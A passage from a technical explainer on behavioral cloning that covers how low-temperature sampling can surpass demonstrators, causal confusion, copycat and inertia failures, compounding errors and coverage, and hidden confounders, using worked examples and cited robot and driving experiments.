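With unlimited data and no limit on what it can represent, a model that minimizes the usual imitation loss reproduces this mixture exactly. When it acts, it in effect picks an expert at random and does what that expert would do. Let $R(f)$ be the average reward that a policy $f$ earns, for example the share of parcels handled properly. Because a policy's average reward is a weighted sum of its action probabilities,

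$$R(\bar f) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} R(f_i) \le \max_i R(f_i)$$

A model that samples from the mixture never beats the best expert, because its accuracy is an average of the experts' accuracies. If three experts are right 60%, 70% and 80% of the time, the model is right 70% of the time.

What can lift the model above them is a setting called *temperature*, written $\tau$, which determines how strongly the model favors its more probable actions. In its usual form, it changes the probabilities to

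$$p_\tau(y \mid x) = \frac{\bar f(y \mid x)^{1/\tau}}{\sum_{y'} \bar f(y' \mid x)^{1/\tau}}$$

A temperature of 1 leaves the action probabilities unchanged. If two actions have probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, the probability of the first rises to 0.69 at a temperature of 0.5, to 0.98 at 0.1, and approaches 1 as the temperature approaches zero. (Zhang and colleagues use a slightly different formula in their proofs, with the same limit.) If each expert has one definite choice in a situation, the mixture probability of an action is the share of experts who choose it. Low-temperature sampling then takes the most popular choice, which amounts to a vote.

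A model that picks the experts' most common action can be right even where each expert is usually wrong. Suppose two experts each take the correct action 45% of the time, and the rest of the time one makes a particular mistake and the other makes a different one. In an equal mixture of the two, the correct action has a probability of 0.45 and each mistake 0.275, so sampling at a low enough temperature almost always picks the correct action.

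Zhang and colleagues prove that low enough temperatures beat the best expert if and only if the most probable action in the mixture earns more on average than that expert does. The condition holds when a single expert usually takes the best action and otherwise picks at random, because the best action is then always the most probable one, and a low temperature removes every error. Something similar happened with the psychologists and the pilots, though their errors weren't purely random.

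### What happened in chess

To test the theory, Zhang and colleagues trained models on records of human games, drawn from a pool of about a billion on the website Lichess. Players there have a rating that rises and falls with their results. The researchers trained one model only on games between players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300 and another up to 1500. Each learned to predict the next character in the written record of a game. The models weren't given the board position or the rules, and their training data didn't include the players' ratings. The researchers then rated each model by having it play 300 games against the chess program Stockfish, set to three different strengths.

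At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500. At ordinary temperatures, they didn't surpass the players they had learned from. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 didn't surpass them at any temperature.

Zhang and colleagues used Stockfish's estimate of the chance of winning after each possible move to find where the improvement came from. For the model trained on players rated up to 1000, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised this estimate by an average of 2.15 percentage points per move. The share of moves that matched Stockfish's first choice rose from 22.6% to 29.6%. Much of the gain came from a few positions, which fits how weak players lose. They play reasonably until they blunder at a critical moment, and if different players blunder in different ways, a vote avoids most of these blunders.

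Zhang and colleagues suggest that the third model failed to improve because a player rated 1500 doesn't resemble a 2000 who makes random mistakes, whereas a player rated 1000 does resemble a 1500 who makes them. As evidence, they found that players' moves varied less in the datasets with higher rating limits. However, they could measure this only in positions that occurred more than 100 times in their sample, which excludes most of the middle of the game. Varied moves also don't show that errors are independent, since players may choose among several good moves and still share a misconception. Another possible explanation is that a model of this size can't play much better than 1500 without seeing the board, since both successful models stopped near that level and the third failed to pass it.

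### Independent errors and shared ones

Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, call this mechanism *skill denoising*. Its main condition is that the experts' errors must be uncorrelated. They tested it with invented facts about fictional people and places. Each simulated expert knew a random fraction of the facts and held a false belief about each remaining fact, with false beliefs drawn separately for each expert. They then trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on 10 million paragraphs written by these experts.

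With 100 experts who each knew only 20% of the facts, the model answered more than 80% of questions correctly at a temperature of zero. At a temperature of 1, its accuracy stayed close to the experts' own. At zero, the model gives the experts' most common answer, which is usually correct because about 20 experts give the true answer to a typical question, while the other 80 are split among many false ones.

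The effect is weaker when there are only two possible actions, because then all the wrong votes go to the same place. Imagine three demonstrators who each have a settled habit for every situation, and whose habits are wrong in 30% of situations, with no connection between one person's bad habits and another's. The majority is wrong when two or all three of them are:

$$3 \times 0.3^2 \times 0.7 + 0.3^3 = 0.216$$

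Low-temperature sampling therefore errs in 21.6% of situations, compared with 30% for ordinary sampling. Its error rate falls to 16.3% with five demonstrators and 7.8% with eleven. If the errors were momentary slips instead of habits, each demonstrator would act correctly 70% of the time in every situation. The correct action would then always be the most common one, and given enough recordings, low-temperature sampling would never err.

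If 60% of the demonstrators follow the same faulty rule of thumb in some situation and the rest act correctly, ordinary sampling errs there 60% of the time and low-temperature sampling errs every time. Recruiting more demonstrators with the same habits doesn't lower either rate. When more than two actions are possible, low-temperature sampling can reproduce the faulty rule even if only a minority follow it, for example when 40% follow it, 30% act correctly and the rest are scattered among other actions. With a single demonstrator, such as the parcel worker, it reproduces every settled habit, because there are no other demonstrators to outnumber that one.

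A low temperature can make a policy better overall but worse in cases where most demonstrators share a faulty rule. For example, five demonstrators might make independent errors in 95% of cases, while three of them share a faulty rule that applies in the other 5%.

| Error rate | Ordinary sampling | Low-temperature sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Cases with independent errors (95%) | 30% | 16.3% |
| Cases where three of five share a faulty rule (5%) | 60% | 100% |
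| All cases | 31.5% | 20.5% |

An engineer who compared only overall error rates would choose a low sampling temperature and get a policy that follows the faulty rule without exception. Always taking the most probable action has the same effect.

Goldberg's data show that real experts' errors can be far from independent. He also averaged all 29 psychologists' ratings for each patient, and this composite correlated 0.35 with the diagnoses, compared with 0.28 for the typical individual. A formula fitted to the composite did no better, at 0.33, presumably because averaging had already removed most of the random variation. Yet the best possible weighted sum of the same test scores reached 0.46.

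The gap between 0.33 and 0.46 comes from how the psychologists as a group weighed the scores. The typical psychologist's formula correlated 0.68 with the best one (the $G$ in the earlier equation). If the rest of each formula had been independent error, averaging 29 psychologists would have raised that correlation to about 0.98, on the rough assumption that they were all equally good. It rose only to 0.72. Most of the error in their weights was in the same direction, so it survived both the averaging and the copying.

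Abreu and colleagues accept that people who aren't experts in a subject often share misconceptions about it, so a vote can't always be relied on. They describe another way to surpass the experts, *skill selection*, which depends on who supplies the data for which situations. For two experts $a$ and $b$, they show that a model can beat both only if

$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[(r_x(f_a) - r_x(f_b))\,(g(a \mid x) - g(b \mid x))\big] > 0$$

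where $r_x$ is an expert's expected reward in situation $x$ and $g(a \mid x)$ is the probability that the data for that situation came from expert $a$. In words, the expert who is better at a situation must tend to be the one who supplies the recordings of it. Suppose two workers each handle one type of parcel perfectly and the other correctly half the time, and that both types are equally common. Each worker is right 75% of the time. If each supplies 90% of the recordings for the type they handle well, even ordinary sampling is right 95% of the time. If they divide both types evenly, it is right only 75% of the time, and the copy is no better than either worker.

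Selection can overcome a majority's faulty rule because votes are counted per recording, not per person. If the two demonstrators who know better supply 70% of the recordings of the exceptional cases, low-temperature sampling gets those cases right. In Abreu and colleagues' experiment on selection, accuracy rose as simulated experts kept more closely to subjects they knew. With enough experts, it was close to perfect even when each knew only 1% of the facts. But the experts' false beliefs still seem to have been drawn separately for each expert, so the experiment did not test whether specialization can overcome a misconception that most of them held.

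If all the demonstrators follow the same faulty rule, there is no better demonstrator to select. Abreu and colleagues also studied *skill generalization*, in which a model combines facts from different experts to answer questions that no single expert could. Their model answered 34% of these questions correctly, compared with 20% for a simple shortcut, and over 60% when it wrote out the intermediate step. The experts in that experiment never wrote anything false, so the result doesn't show whether a model could correct an error that all its demonstrators share.

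## Why do trained policies rely on cues the demonstrator ignored?

A policy can fail even if its demonstrator never makes a mistake, because the policy may rely on a substituted cue. The parcel company's policy relied on the logo, which coincided perfectly with the tape. In the best-known experiments on substituted cues, the cues coincided closely but not perfectly, and the policies still relied on the wrong one.

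The policies that failed in these experiments had more information than the ones that worked. An extra input can't make the demonstrator harder to predict, since a policy can ignore it. *DSSP* (2026) proves this for diffusion policies, a common kind of robot policy: adding past observations to the input never raises the lowest imitation loss such a policy can reach. But a policy with a lower loss can still do worse when it acts on its own. De Haan and colleagues named this failure *causal confusion*, or causal misidentification. A cloned policy fails this way when it treats something that merely accompanies the demonstrator's actions as their cause.

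### How a brake light can look like a reason to brake

De Haan and colleagues give the example of two driving policies trained on the same recordings. One gets images of the road and the dashboard, which has a brake light, and the other gets the same images with the dashboard masked. Both reach a low loss, but only the second drives well, because the first has learned to brake when the brake light is on.

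Suppose, for example, that a recording has 10,000 frames, and a pedestrian steps into the road ten times and stays for 100 frames each time. The driver brakes in exactly those frames. The light comes on one frame after braking starts and goes off one frame after braking ends.

| Pedestrian in the road | Brake light | Frames | Driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | On | 990 | Brakes |
| Yes | Off | 10 | Brakes |
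| No | On | 10 | Doesn't brake |
| No | Off | 8,990 | Doesn't brake |

A policy that brakes whenever the light is on matches the driver's action in 9,980 frames, or 99.8%. But the light comes on only after the car brakes, so in a rollout the policy never brakes and hits all ten pedestrians.

Causal inference notation can express what went wrong. The conditional probability $p(\text{brake} \mid \text{light on})$ is the share of frames with the light on in which the driver brakes, which is 990 out of 1,000, or 0.99. The interventional probability $p(\text{brake} \mid do(\text{light on}))$ is how often the driver would brake if someone switched the light on by hand at random moments. The driver would ignore the light and keep braking for pedestrians, who are present in 10% of frames, so this probability is 0.10. The probability of braking would also be 0.10 if someone switched the light off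 by hand. In a rollout, the policy's own braking controls the light, so the light no longer provides any information about pedestrians.

De Haan and colleagues apply the same reasoning to the whole observation. Recent events, including the demonstrator's last action, influence everything the learner sees now. All of the observed features can be correlated with the demonstrator's next action, but only some affect it. The team proves, under mild assumptions, that a learner can predict how the demonstrator would respond to every such intervention only if it has identified the features the demonstrator responds to.

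### Adding the previous action to the input

To produce causal confusion on purpose, de Haan and colleagues gave policies the demonstrator's previous action as an extra input. They used MountainCar (a weak car has to rock its way up a hill), Hopper (a simulated one-legged robot) and the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. In the Atari games, the previous action appeared as a small number in a corner of the screen. Comparison policies saw the ordinary screen in the Atari games, and random noise in place of the previous action in MountainCar and Hopper. The demonstrators were programs trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with a reward).

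All the policies predicted held-out actions almost perfectly. As the number of demonstrations grew, the comparison policies approached the demonstrators' scores. The policies that saw the previous action either needed many more demonstrations to do as well or never did. In Pong, they had a lower loss on held-out demonstrations than the comparison policies but scored worse in the game.

The same pattern appeared in the driving experiments in *Monocular Plan View Networks for Autonomous Driving* (Wang, Devin and colleagues, 2019), where nobody had planted a cue. The demonstrator was the built-in navigation system of the video game Grand Theft Auto V, which supplied 2.5 million frames. The policies received the view from the windshield and an overhead plan of nearby cars and pedestrians. In some versions, the plan also showed the path the car had just taken. The researchers tested each policy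 in eight places outside the training data, and the game's navigation system took over whenever the car got stuck.

| Overhead plan | Held-out loss | Takeovers per 100 m | Collisions per 100 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facing the direction of travel, no path | 0.989 | 1.30 | 3.38 |
| Facing the direction of travel, with path | 0.834 | 2.94 | 6.49 |
| North at the top, no path | 0.969 | 1.70 | 2.46 |
| North at the top, with path | 0.853 | 2.56 | 6.60 |

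The held-out figure that Wang and colleagues call perplexity is actually the negative log-likelihood that behavioral cloning minimizes. A loss of 0.989 means that the policy typically gave the demonstrator's action a probability of about 37%, and 0.834 means about 43%. The policies that saw the path predicted the demonstrator better but crashed roughly twice as often (6.49 ± 5.72 collisions against 3.38 ± 2.55). The results varied widely between runs, though the difference appeared with both kinds of plan.

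Wang and colleagues blame overfitting to the situations the demonstrator got into. De Haan and colleagues count the same figures as strong evidence of causal confusion. The figures alone aren't enough to decide between these explanations, because they don't show which features the policies were responding to.

### Searching for the cues that matter

De Haan and colleagues also proposed a remedy. If an observation has $n$ features and the demonstrator responds to an unknown subset of them, there are $2^n$ subsets to consider. Training a separate policy for each would take far too long, so they train one network to cover them all. For each training example, the computer picks a random subset, sets the other features to zero, and tells the network which ones it has removed:

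$$\pi_G(x) = f_\phi(x \odot G,\; G)$$

Here $x$ is the observation and $G$ is a list of $n$ ones and zeros, with a one for each feature that the policy may use. Multiplying $x$ by $G$ feature by feature ($\odot$) sets the other features to zero. After training, an engineer can change $G$ to get a policy that uses only the road or only the dashboard.

What remains is to find the right $G$. One way is to let the policy act. The computer picks a subset, runs the policy for an episode, records the total reward, and repeats. To avoid trying every subset, it assumes that each feature raises or lowers the result by a fixed amount $w_i$, estimates these amounts by linear regression, and picks promising subsets more often:

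$$p(G) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i G_i\Big)$$

With 30 features, there are more than a billion subsets, but the method estimates only about 30 weights. At the end, it keeps the features with positive weights.

The other way is to ask the demonstrator. The computer collects situations in which the policies for different subsets disagree most, such as an empty road with the brake light on, and the demonstrator says what they would do in each. The computer then chooses the subset whose policy best matches the answers.

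On MountainCar and Hopper, running tens of episodes was enough for the method to identify the right features and produce policies that performed nearly as well as comparison policies that had never seen the previous action. For the Atari games, de Haan and colleagues first had to compress each picture into 30 or 50 numbers. The policies found by the search then matched the comparison policies on Pong and UpNDown and improved on plain cloning in Enduro. In Pong, they randomized the numbers that the search had rejected and turned the result back into a picture. The planted digit changed, but the ball and paddles did not move.

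Asking the demonstrator was less reliable. It helped on MountainCar and Hopper but not on the Atari games, perhaps because agreeing with an expert is an imperfect stand-in for scoring points.

The search also depends on *disentangled* inputs, in which each number describes one aspect of the situation. When de Haan and colleagues mixed MountainCar's three inputs together by a fixed rotation, the reward dropped from -137 to -145 after running episodes and from -140 to -165 after expert queries. Camera images are much harder to disentangle. The network in *Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion* (2025) turns images into 153,600 numbers, which have far too many subsets to try them all.

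Both versions of the search need something beyond the recordings, either episodes or a demonstrator who can answer questions. De Haan and colleagues checked whether the recordings alone would be enough, using a standard statistical test of whether a feature still carries information about the action once the previous situation and action are known. In MountainCar, the two real causes carried only 0.013 and 0.019 bits and the planted cue carried 0.027, so none of the three would look like a cause. The test fails because the car's position and speed follow from its situation a moment before, so they add almost no new information.

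### Cars that stay stopped

In *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019) found policies relying on a substitute cue that no one had deliberately added. They trained the policies to drive through a simulated town using a camera image, the car's speed, and a command such as "take the next right". Some of the cars stopped, for example at a red light, and never set off again. In the recordings, a stationary car nearly always stays still in the next moment, so a speed of zero strongly predicts no throttle. Codevilla and colleagues call this the inertia problem.

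The demonstrator was a program that kept the car at a target speed unless something was in the way. It presumably used the car's speed as an input, but a low speed would normally have made it accelerate. The policy learned the opposite association from the same input. So a substituted cue can be one that the demonstrator also used, but in a different way.

When Codevilla and colleagues trained policies on more hours of driving (2, 10, 50 and 100), a larger share of episodes failed through inertia. In most conditions, 10 hours gave the best results overall. They explain that most driving consists of a few simple behaviors, so extra hours add mostly ordinary moments.

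As a partial remedy, they also trained the network to estimate the car's speed from the image. This encourages it to rely on visible cues for going slowly, such as a traffic light. Some cars still got stuck, but the success rate in a new town with new weather rose from 66% to 90% on empty streets. The gains were smaller in traffic, from 54% to 56% in regular traffic and from 13% to 24% in dense traffic.

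A policy can also avoid getting stuck by using more throttle, but it then hits other cars more often. Samsami, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Imitative Model for Autonomous Driving*, therefore count both inertia failures, where the car gets stuck, and collisions. Their method compresses the scene into 128 features and keeps those whose past values help predict the car's speed, which left only two. It reduced inertia failures by more than 75% and collisions by more than 30%.

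### Policies that repeat the last action

Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020) named the copycat problem in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, and a stopped car that stays stopped is one case of it. Suppose a driver waits at a red light for 300 frames and then drives for 100. A policy that always repeats the driver's previous action gets every frame right except the one in which the light turns green. In a rollout, the policy starts by braking and then repeats its own previous action, so it keeps braking after the light changes.

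Wen and colleagues expect the problem when the demonstrator's actions change slowly and the learner can work out the previous action from what it sees. Two successive camera images are enough for this, because the difference between them shows how the car has just moved.

Wen and colleagues tested the idea on six simulated robots. The policies saw the positions of the joints but not their speeds, so they needed at least two successive observations to tell how the robot was moving. For each robot, the researchers trained a small network to predict the next action from the previous nine actions alone. A copycat policy's actions should be easier to predict this way than the demonstrator's, and for all six robots they were. The prediction error for the policy's actions was about a third of that for the demonstrator's on HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, and less than a thirtieth on the humanoid.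 The more predictable a policy's actions were relative to the demonstrator's, the smaller the share of the demonstrator's reward it tended to earn. One policy for Walker2d, a pair of legs, kept the right knee extended when it should have bent it, and the robot fell over.

Their remedy is to train a network in two parts, with an opponent. An encoder $E$ turns the observations into a summary $e_t$, and a decoder $F$ chooses the action from that summary. The opponent $D$ tries to recover the previous action from the summary, and the encoder learns to make this difficult. But removing every trace of the previous action would also remove much of what the policy needs, since the right action is often the same as the last one. So Wen and colleagues also give the opponent the demonstrator's current action $a_t$. The encoder then gains nothing by hiding what the two actions have in common, and removes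 only what is peculiar to the previous one. Leaving out a further term that limits how much information the summary can hold, the objective is

$$\min_{E,F}\,\max_{D}\;\; \mathcal{L}\big(F(e_t),\,a_t\big) \;-\; \alpha\,\mathcal{L}\big(D(e_t, a_t),\,a_{t-1}\big)$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the prediction error and $\alpha$ sets how much weight the opponent gets.

| Simulated robot | Cloning, one observation | Cloning, two observations | Wen and colleagues' method | Demonstrator |
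|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1300 | 1750 | 2150 | 2348 |
| HalfCheetah | -38 | 820 | 1250 | 1336 |
| Hopper | 275 | 293 | 1086 | 1780 |
| Humanoid | 587 | 565 | 671 | 4963 |
| Reacher | -79 | -64 | -54 | -10 |
| Walker2d | 363 | 592 | 1296 | 2428 |

Adding an earlier observation raised plain cloning's average reward on five of the six robots, but the copycat problem kept the policies from benefiting nearly as much as they could have. On Hopper, a version of the method without the information limit predicted the demonstrator's held-out actions more than ten times worse than plain cloning did, but earned more than twice the average reward.

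Wen and colleagues also tried de Haan and colleagues' search, with 100 interactions. Ant and Humanoid have too many inputs for the search to run, and on the other four robots it did worse than plain cloning from two observations. Wen and colleagues' own method requires the engineer to know in advance that the previous action is the misleading cue, and they report that it has not yet brought a significant improvement when the inputs are images.

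### Is anything confounded?

In *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (2021), Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues accept that these failures happen but deny that confusion about causes explains them. In statistics, a common cause misleads a learner only if it is missing from the data, and they found no such cause missing in de Haan and colleagues' experiments.

In the brake-light table, the probabilities of 0.99 and 0.10 differ because both leave out the road. A policy that sees both the road and the light can learn how often the driver brakes when the road is empty and the light is on. In the recordings the driver never does, and that would still be true if someone switched the light on by hand. When the input includes everything the driver responds to, the conditional and interventional probabilities agree. Schulte and Poupart (2024), in *Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal*, prove a similar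 result about a different quantity, the effect of an action on the reward, for learners that see everything the demonstrator saw.

Behavioral cloning would therefore learn to ignore the light if it had unlimited recordings that include every combination of features and a policy flexible enough to fit them. Spencer and colleagues conclude that when it doesn't, either there are too few data or the policy is too limited. In the table, only 20 of the 10,000 frames distinguish the light from the pedestrian, and a network could easily miss or memorize them.

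A limited policy can go wrong even with unlimited data. Suppose that, however long it trains, the network misjudges whether a pedestrian is there in a random 1% of frames. Among frames where the light is off and the network detects a pedestrian, about 90 of every 100 are false alarms. The policy that best predicts the driver's actions therefore gives braking a probability of 0.10 in these frames. If it then takes the most likely action, it never begins to brake, even though its loss is as low as it can be and the images show everything the driver saw.

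Spencer and colleagues describe this as covariate shift, a change in how often different inputs occur. The recordings contain situations that the demonstrator's actions led to, but in a rollout the policy's own actions determine which situations arise. A policy that rarely errs on the recordings can therefore err often in a rollout if its errors occur mostly in situations that its actions make common.

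### How errors compound

Let $\varepsilon$ be the probability that the policy departs from the demonstrator's choice at any one step, measured in situations the demonstrator got into. Let $T$ be the number of steps in a rollout, and let $J(\pi)$ be the expected total cost of following a policy $\pi$, where each bad step costs at most 1. For behavioral cloning, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell proved in 2011 that

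$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\varepsilon$$

where $\hat\pi$ is the cloned policy and $\pi^*$ the demonstrator. The square comes from the worst case, in which a single mistake takes the policy somewhere unfamiliar and every later step goes wrong too. A mistake at the first step can then ruin $T$ steps, one at the second step $T-1$, and so on. Adding up these losses, each multiplied by $\varepsilon$, gives about $T^2\varepsilon/2$, which is within the bound.

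The bound is much lower if $\varepsilon$ is the error rate in the situations the policy itself gets into. Engineers can train for those situations by having the demonstrator label them, as a method called DAgger does. The bound is then

$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + uT\varepsilon$$

where $u$ is the most that one mistake can cost if the demonstrator takes over right afterwards. With 1,000 steps, an error rate of 1 in 10,000 and $u = 1$, the extra cost is at most 0.1, compared with 100 under the other bound.

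Spencer and colleagues distinguish three regimes. In the *easy* regime, the policy is flexible enough to represent the demonstrator's behavior exactly, so more data can reduce $\varepsilon$ to zero and neither bound matters. In the *hard* regime, some error is unavoidable and the policy can reach situations that the demonstrator never visits, so the $T^2\varepsilon$ growth is inevitable unless the demonstrator helps again.

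The *Goldilocks* regime lies between them. Some error is unavoidable there, but the demonstrator visits, at least rarely, every situation that the policy will. Let $C$ be the largest factor by which the policy visits a situation more often than the demonstrator did. An empty road with the brake light on makes up 0.1% of the invented recording. A policy that starts braking and then can't stop might spend 90% of its time there, so $C$ would be at least 900. Behavioral cloning's extra cost in this regime is at most the smaller of $TCu\varepsilon$ and $T^2\varepsilon$.

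For this regime, Spencer and colleagues propose running the policy in a simulator to see which situations it reaches, then giving more weight to the recorded frames that resemble them. The ten frames with an empty road and the light on would count 900 times as much, so errors on them would add far more to the training loss. If the weights are accurate, the bound falls to $uT\varepsilon$ without asking the demonstrator anything new.

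They couldn't demonstrate the benefit on the standard test tasks, because plain cloning already did nearly as well as the demonstrators there. They take this as evidence that the tasks are in the easy regime, and suspect that earlier teams reported failures because they had trained their networks less thoroughly. When they added the previous action to the input, the average reward on MountainCar rose slightly, from -107.8 to -105.4, whereas de Haan and colleagues had found a clear loss. On two harder tasks the reward fell, from 5349 to 4451 on Walker2d and from 3353 to 2919 on Ant. Those differences are smaller than the spread between runs, so the extra input may still have done some harm, but these results can't settle it.

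The two sides agree on more than the word "causal" suggests. De Haan and colleagues attribute causal confusion to the shift from the demonstrator's situations to the policy's, and Spencer and colleagues accept that policies rely on features that predict the demonstrator's actions but mislead in a rollout. Neither side relies on recordings alone to fix a bad case, and the remedies on both sides use episodes, a simulator or the demonstrator. Spencer and colleagues also concede that if the learner's observations lack something the demonstrator acted on, the problem is causal and even unlimited data won't solve it. *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (2026) lists causal confusion, the copycat problem and feedback-driven covariate shift as names for variations of one problem.

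Researchers still disagree about whether enough data and a better network would eliminate the problem. Codevilla and colleagues' results seem to count against that view, since cars got stuck more often after training on more data. But their recordings all came from one small town, and Spencer and colleagues' argument for it assumes recordings that include every kind of situation. The demonstrator program also knew the exact position of every car and pedestrian, so some of the stalling may be due to information the trained policy lacked.

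### Is coverage the bottleneck?

*BPP* (Sobol Mark, Liang and colleagues, 2026) examined this question using current robot policies and tasks that require memory. In one task, a simulated robot must enter the password 1112134 on nine buttons whose positions change each time. After pressing a 1, the robot needs to know what it pressed earlier to tell whether to press 1, 2 or 3 next. Policies that received a few past images along with the current one did better than earlier reports of copycat policies would suggest.

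One reason was that these policies predict a chunk of future actions at once. Sobol Mark and colleagues trained a small classifier to predict from a policy's internal features how many buttons the robot had pressed. The classifier's error was 7.2 times as high in rollouts as on demonstrations for policies trained to predict 10 actions at a time, but 2.9 times as high for policies trained to predict 50. The 50-action policies also entered the password much more accurately. They kept most of this advantage even when the robot carried out only 10 actions before predicting again, so the benefit came mainly from training on longer chunks. Repeating the last action is probably a good guess for the next step but a poor one for a step far ahead, so longer chunks would make copying less useful. Shorter chunks hardly affected a policy that received the number of pressed buttons as an input.

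That policy still did much better than the ones that had to work the number out from images. Sobol Mark and colleagues therefore tried adding a second training objective, an *auxiliary loss* that rewarded the network for predicting the correct number. If the trouble was that the network had no reason to keep track of its progress, this should have fixed it. The network did become better at counting on new demonstrations. In rollouts, its accuracy fell from 86% to 18%, not far above the 14% that guessing among seven possibilities would give. The policy's score on the task dropped from 55.5% to 19.0%. (The score is the share of buttons pressed in the correct order, not the share of passwords completed.)

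Sobol Mark and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck is coverage, the proportion of situations a policy will meet that appear in the demonstrations. The number of possible histories grows exponentially with their length, and skilled operators rarely record a fumbled press followed by a recovery. *Addressing Limitations of State-Aware Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2023) similarly argues that the more variables a driving policy observes, such as its own speed or earlier commands, the more thinly the training data cover the situations it may meet.

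An experiment on a real robot supports this conclusion, and therefore much of Spencer and colleagues' case. The robot had to swap two mugs in a coffee machine. With 200 demonstrations, a policy given regularly spaced past images succeeded in 5% of attempts, while Sobol Mark and colleagues' own method succeeded in 60%. Adding demonstrations at first made the policy worse, but with enough of them, from a pool of 900, it caught up with their method.

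Both sides' accounts predict that the method should help. It replaces the regularly spaced images with a few from key moments, such as just after the robot has picked up a mug. A vision-language model, which can answer questions about images, finds these moments by following a short instruction that a person has written for the task. The method averaged 53.6% over four real tasks, compared with 12.8% for regularly spaced images and 14.4% for no past images. Using only key moments improves coverage, because far fewer different histories are possible. But it also means that a person has specified which parts of the past matter, which is what de Haan and colleagues' search was meant to discover.

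The auxiliary-loss experiment doesn't separate them either. Its result makes it unlikely, at least on this one simulated task, that the only problem was that training didn't reward counting. But the network learned to count from the same demonstrations, which may contain other cues to the number of pressed buttons. If operators press at a steady pace, for example, the arm's movement over the last few seconds could be a good guide to how many buttons they have pressed. A network that relied on this cue would count well on demonstrations and badly after its own first fumble. De Haan and colleagues could call that a substituted cue, and Sobol Mark and colleagues could call it poor coverage. Under either description, the demonstrations contain too few fumbles to distinguish the pace from the count.

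Even an endless stream of recordings from a skilled demonstrator may contain few of the situations that a policy's own mistakes create. *Behavioral Cloning Mystery* (2026) compares policies with and without past observations on streaming data, in which new demonstrations keep arriving. Again, the policies that saw past observations fitted the demonstrations better but could still perform worse. The paper suggests that these policies may copy the previous action, or that their larger input space may leave more room for unfamiliar inputs, but it doesn't choose between the two explanations.

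To separate the two accounts, researchers would have to improve coverage without breaking the misleading coincidence. In the driving example, they could train one policy on the original streets plus many new ones where the brake light still comes on only for pedestrians and goes off a frame after they leave. They could train another on the original streets plus many frames in which the light is on and the road is empty. Both additions should help if coverage in general matters, but only the second should make the car brake in time if the coincidence matters. Sobol Mark and colleagues' extra mug demonstrations came from five operators with different strategies and speeds, so they probably improved coverage and broke the coincidence at the same time.

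## What happens when demonstrators use information the learner cannot see?

Suppose the worker in the parcel example also shakes every parcel that lacks double tape. The ten fragile ones rattle, so she handles those gently too, and she now protects all 200 fragile parcels at the first site. The camera films everything she does but doesn't record the rattling, because it has no microphone.

Of the 770 recorded parcels without double tape, the worker handled 10 gently, and nothing in the images distinguishes those 10 from the rest. The loss is lowest when the policy gives gentle handling a probability of 10/770, or 1.3%, for every such parcel. If the policy always takes the most likely action, it agrees with the worker on 990 of the 1,000 parcels, an imitation score of 99%. At the second site, where 100 fragile parcels have no double tape, the same policy protects none of them. A policy that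 samples its actions protects about one, while the worker would probably detect most of them by sound.

Ten times as many recordings would show about 100 gentle cases among 7,700, which is still 1.3%. Copying the shake wouldn't help either, because the policy would reproduce the movement but still have no sound to act on. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) describes a real example of this problem in driving, where humans react to horns and screeching tires but a self-driving car that relies on cameras or lidar (a laser distance sensor) gets no sound.

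### When missing information does no harm

Some of what a demonstrator privately knows doesn't affect the result. Suppose the worker lifts parcels with her left hand whenever her right wrist aches. A policy can't observe the ache, but it can use the left hand equally often and handle the parcels just as well. *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim, 2022) gives an exact test for distinguishing such cases from the harmful ones.

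The test uses a causal diagram, in which an arrow runs from each cause to each of its effects. First, delete the arrows that leave the action. Any connection that remains between the action $X$ and the result $Y$ is then due to something other than the action's own effect. Next, look for a set of features $Z$, all visible to the learner, that blocks every remaining connection:

$$(Y \perp\!\!\!\perp X \mid Z) \;\text{ in the diagram without the arrows leaving } X$$

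If such a set exists, a policy that copies how often the demonstrator took each action for each value of $Z$ will get the same distribution of results as the demonstrator. If none exists, success isn't guaranteed, because imitation fails in at least one world that fits the diagram. The ache passes the test because it doesn't affect breakage. The rattle fails because a parcel's fragile contents cause both the gentle handling and the risk of breaking, and the camera records nothing that blocks this connection.

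Zhang and colleagues give an extreme example from highway driving. A driver should speed up exactly when two yes-or-no signals agree. The recordings show one signal but not the other, the tail light of the car in front, and the two are unrelated. The driver sees both and is always right. A clone that sees only the first signal copies the driver's recorded behavior perfectly but is right only half the time.

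The test also shows that an extra visible feature can make imitation worse. In another simulated highway, the demonstrator responds to the car ahead and its tail light. A driver in the left lane brakes in response to the same tail light and to the weather, which also affects the result. The demonstrator's speed doesn't depend on the weather, but a policy that uses the left car's braking as a clue to the tail light does. The policy's distribution of results was 0.29 away from the demonstrator's with the left car among its inputs, and 0.002 away without it.

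Somebody has to draw the diagram from knowledge that the recordings don't contain, and if the diagram is wrong, the test's result can be wrong too. Zhang and colleagues show that when a problem doesn't pass the test, imitation is sometimes still possible if the recordings include an intermediate outcome through which the action has all of its effect on the result. The learner can then look for a policy that reproduces the demonstrator's distribution of that outcome.

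### When a policy's own actions count as evidence

Giving the policy a memory does not always make up for a hidden fact, even though the fact may leave traces over time. Suppose parcels arrive in crates of 20, and half the crates hold only fragile parcels while the other half hold only sturdy ones. The worker shakes each crate and then treats all 20 parcels alike. A policy that can look back at earlier actions predicts every recorded action except the first one in each crate. In a rollout, it has to guess the first action. It then repeats that guess for the other 19 parcels, because in the recordings a gentle start always meant a fragile crate. As a result, half of the fragile crates get rough handling throughout.

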